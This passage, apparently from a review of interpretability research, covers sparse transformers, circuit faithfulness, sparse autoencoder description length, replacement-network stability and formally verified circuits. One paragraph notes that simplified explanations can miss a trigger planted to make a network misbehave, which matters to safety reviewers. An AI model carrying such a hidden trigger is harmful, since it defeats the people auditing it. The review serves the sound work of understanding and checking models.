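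They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation-mark type and mapped the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. This could let people study a sparse model while using an efficient one, but the tests covered only two tasks.

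### Small circuits that the model does not use

The comparison of circuit sizes depends on the search used to find the circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. Training would not have rewarded the model for learning the nonsense task, so the search must have produced this behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

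In another task, the model had to refer to the first of two people as "him" or "her". All the examples used in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero.

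Drori used zero ablation and acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. In July 2026 they tested whether a short rule can predict when a single nonzero weight matters:

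1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write rules that describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule holds, and then only where it does not. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on ten new samples of text.

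Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only on tokens where the rule holds reduces that increase to 0.0001, a 90% recovery. Restoring it only on the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0008, a 20% recovery. The rule therefore passes. Rules that hold for more than half of all tokens do not count.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
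| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Single weights have larger effects in sparse models, which makes a rule easier to test, but the sparse models also did better when the weights compared had effects of similar size.

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have roles that the rules could not express, since the rules mostly referred to a few neighbouring tokens. A successful rule also predicts only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

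### Restricting activations instead

It may be cheaper to limit how many units are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories and kept only the K largest activations in each MLP. Across 35 models, the loss was approximately

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream. To reduce K from 64 to 8 without raising the loss, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

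In the main model, M was 32 and K was 8. A language model wrote descriptions of its units, and these predicted with 87% accuracy whether a unit was active, compared with 61% for an unrestricted model with the same loss and 67% for an unrestricted model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. The improvement therefore comes from the limit on activations, not the extra width.

The unrestricted model with the same loss had an M of 4, so transparency required an eightfold increase in width in total. Only eight units per MLP contribute to the output for each token, but the model still has to compute all 8,192 activations to find them.

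## Simple explanations against faithful ones

A network trained to be sparse is easier to follow but needs far more computation. If researchers leave the network as it is and shorten the explanation instead, the explanation becomes less accurate. In information theory, this is a trade-off between rate and distortion. For a compressed photograph, the rate is the number of bits in the file, and the distortion is the difference between the compressed picture and the original. For an explanation, the rate is the number of bits needed to state it, and the distortion is the error in its predictions about the network.

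Suppose a network receives ten yes-or-no values, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. It outputs the first value for every combination except one, for which it outputs the opposite.

| Explanation | Bits | Average error | Correct on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is always no | 0 | About 50% | No |
| The output is the first fact | 3.3 | 0.1% | No |
| The output is the first fact, with one exception | 13.3 | 0% | Yes |

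Picking out one of ten facts takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and picking out one of 1,024 inputs takes 10 bits. These counts assume that the writer and the reader have already agreed on the form of the explanation. The last 10 bits, which identify the exception, are not useful if that input never occurs in practice. But if somebody planted it as a trigger to make the network misbehave, the shorter explanation omits the fact that a safety reviewer most needs.

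### Where a shorter explanation goes wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures how complex a function is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The lowest error that an explanation of complexity k or less can achieve never rises as k grows.

Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the network's function must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also compute the network's function. This is impossible because the network's function has no program that short.

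This follows almost directly from the definition, but the disagreement may be confined to one input that never occurs, in which case the average error is zero. The complexity is also that of the function, not of the weights. The two-unit French detector has six weights, but one sentence describes its output perfectly, and a network with billions of weights could also compute something simple. No general method can determine a function's Kolmogorov complexity.

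The theorem compares only inputs and outputs, but it also covers interventions if we treat each intervention as part of the input. The function we have to explain can then be much more complex, as it was for the French detector.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) measures how many of 16 image blocks, each with four possible values, are enough to recover every prediction of a fixed digit classifier. The answer depends on which inputs are considered. Eleven blocks were enough for 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions. Most of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like a digit, so 11 blocks may be enough for reading handwriting, but not for a guarantee that covers every possible input.

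### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that the number of active entries is the wrong measure of a sparse autoencoder's simplicity, and that researchers should count bits. To send someone an activation vector, we have to state which entries are active and how strong each one is. With L₀ active entries, a dictionary of D entries and B bits per strength, this takes at most about

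L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

With 8 bits per strength, the sparser of these two descriptions is the longer one:

| Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per active entry | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 8 + 14 = 22 | 440 |
| 16 | 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 8 + 20 = 28 | 448 |

The recipient also needs the dictionary, but only once. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 25,000 entries contains 25,000 × 768 ≈ 19 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, sending it adds about 154 bits per activation vector if we send a million vectors, but only 1.5 bits if we send 100 million.

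Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 65 of 25,000 entries active and 7 bits per strength. The autoencoder's description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is ever active. This takes about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, though the comparison favours it somewhat because it explains only 93% of the variance.

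They also trained autoencoders on MNIST digits and compared versions with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small dots and fragments, while very wide ones with few active entries learned almost complete digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but it rests on one simple data set and on how the entries look.

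Counting bits also changes the case for feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". If we ignore activation strengths, an entry that is active with probability p takes an average of H(p) bits per input to describe, where H is the binary entropy.

| How often A and B occur together | Average active entries (two / three entries) | Bits (two / three entries) |
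|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.69 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active entries, but it shortens the description only when the two features occur together often enough.

A short description can still be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each entry separately and combine the meanings. A linear decoder meets this requirement for vectors by adding up its entries, but that does not guarantee that the meanings combine as simply. The bit count also excludes the words needed to explain what each entry means.

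### Equal error, different losses

Reconstruction error is only one way to measure distortion. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, July 2026) shows that two reconstructions with the same error and sparsity can preserve different information. For example, given the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), one autoencoder might return (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one active entry per vector and have a total squared error of 0.25. But if we refit ridge probes on each reconstruction, the first autoencoder changes only the predictions for the first feature, and the second changes only those for the second feature.

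Deshpande therefore added a term to the training loss that fits ridge probes for random targets to both the original activations and their reconstructions, and penalises differences between the two sets of predictions. In three pairs of training runs on one layer of GPT-2 small, this reduced the differences by 10.6% to 11.4% on new activations, with slightly lower reconstruction error. Between 67% and 69% of random targets were clearly better preserved, but 9% to 10% were clearly worse.

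Better probes came with reconstructions that were better for some purposes and worse for others. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to its original ones than with the standard autoencoder, but its accuracy on the missing-name task was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a single comparison on Pythia-160m, probes limited to five dictionary entries were also slightly worse at detecting known concepts.

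If researchers know in advance which properties matter, they can choose the targets accordingly. On an artificial data set, this reduced the distortion of the chosen family of properties by 25% without visibly worsening reconstruction. The general-purpose version of the loss cannot guarantee that any particular property is preserved.

### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Researchers often describe a language model through a replacement network, which stands in for part of the model and has more readable units. This network can be a sparse autoencoder, or a transcoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active entries. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these entries stay the same when a sentence is reworded.

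They replaced one word with a synonym (a minor change), replaced every content word before the target word (medium), or had a language model rephrase the sentence (major). They then compared the 20 strongest entries before and after each change. For sparse autoencoders, the table gives the shared entries as a fraction of all entries in either list, averaged over layers.

| Model | Minor | Medium | Major |
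|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 corresponds to about 11 shared entries out of 20, and 0.13 to about 5. Transcoders, tested on the first four models, had overlaps of 0.57 to 0.79 for minor changes and 0.31 to 0.54 for major ones.

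These figures come from a search for the worst case, so they do not measure the effect of a typical paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of its paraphrases, took the smallest box that contains them, and searched the box for the activation that changed the top 20 most. In one example, four of the top eight entries for a request about how to "culture" a sample were biological. Within the box for swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", the search found an activation that removed all four. But a box with hundreds of dimensions contains many combinations that no paraphrase produces, so an attacker who can only choose words may not be able to produce that activation.

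### Certifying an error bound

A search can find a bad case but can't show that there is no worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculate a bound δ that holds for every activation in the box. No coordinate of the replacement's output can differ from the network's by more than δ. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the box of activations at one layer.
2. Calculate the range of values that each unit's input can take over the box.
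3. Enclose the unit's nonlinear function between two parallel lines over that range. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output always lies between ¾x and ¾x + ¾.
4. Carry these limits through both the network's computation and the replacement's, subtract one from the other, and find the largest possible difference in any coordinate.

The bound is always valid, but it can be much larger than the true maximum because the enclosures include values that never occur. The largest difference found by a search is a lower limit, so the true maximum lies between the two. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements really are less accurate there.

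They then retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. This made the certified bound about 90% tighter and reduced the average number of active entries from 74 to 14, so the simpler replacement had the stronger guarantee over the boxes of paraphrases.

The bound is still loose. Its median was about 50, while half of the boxes extended no more than 0.7 from their centre in any coordinate. Retraining also raised the bound close to the original activations. When Ladner and Althoff shrank every box to 0.01 on each side, the median bound was 11 for the original autoencoder and 30 for the retrained one. Retraining seems to make the autoencoder less accurate on ordinary inputs but reduce its errors further away.

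The same ranges can certify that an individual entry stays in the top 20, which it must if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only 2 to 3 of the 20 strongest entries passed this test. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases. A faithful replacement should change when the model does, so some of the instability comes from GPT-2. How much is unclear, because an entry that fails the test may still stay in the top 20 for every real paraphrase.

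Each certificate covers a single layer. To certify the whole model, the possible outputs of each layer would have to fit inside the box assumed for the next, and at layer 6 the boxes were about five times too small. The retraining results are also limited to GPT-2.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A circuit is a different kind of short explanation, usually measured by its number of components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find small circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. Their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u units that reproduces the network's output on one input when every other unit is removed.

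This problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs makes the problem harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every input on which it might fail. Simas proves a related result, that checking whether one of a function's inputs is unnecessary is coNP-complete when the function is given as a compact logic circuit. A single counterexample shows that the input is necessary, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly.

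Adolfi and colleagues prove that the minimum circuit size is hard even to approximate, so settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help in general. The difficulty remains when the search is restricted to shallow networks.

They found an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one unit whose removal breaks it. To find one, they list the units in any order, assuming that the full list works and the empty list does not, and test the first half. If it works, they search within it for a point where adding one unit turns a failing circuit into a working one. If it fails, they search for that point between the half and the full list. Each test halves the range left to search, so ten tests are enough for 1,024 units. The other units in the resulting circuit may still be unnecessary.

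These are worst-case results, so circuits may be easier to find in the networks people train, and modern solvers often handle large instances of NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that real networks are easier, because existing search methods such as ACDC often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is indirect, since a poor search method can also fail on an easy problem.

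### Circuits with proofs

Most circuit searches test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove it for every input in a region, such as all small changes to an image. They connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and use a verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount across the region. The search removes a component only if the verifier can still prove this for the remaining circuit.

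| Image collection | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The method guarantees that all the proved circuits hold over the region. This guarantee required only about one to three more components on average, but far more computation than the sampled searches, which took less than a second.

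A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. The verifier lets them take any values the network can produce over the region, instead of fixing them at zero or at their means. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, only 33% to 63% passed this test. Finding circuits that always passed took up to 90 minutes each.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Suppose six components compute b, a, a, a ⊕ b, a ⊕ b and 0, where a and b are bits and ⊕ is the exclusive-or. The output is the exclusive-or of all six, which is b because everything else cancels.

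| Type of minimality | Example | What happens when components are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing component 1 breaks it |
| Locally minimal | 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| Subset-minimal | 2, 4 | Removing any one or more breaks it |
| Smallest possible | 1 | No smaller circuit works |

A search that removes one component at a time can stop at a circuit of the second type. It always reaches the third type if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees, provided that the region for the outside components includes the region for the inputs and that their possible values can be combined freely. Another algorithm calculates a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and some of the circuits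 they found were exactly that size.

These proofs concern agreement with the network itself, unlike the certificates of stability across datasets. However, they cover only small changes to chosen images, not new images of the same kind. The networks are small vision models, and for three of the four collections the components are whole convolutional filters, so the searches deal with far fewer parts than a language model has. Current verifiers cannot handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff had to certify theirs one layer at a time.
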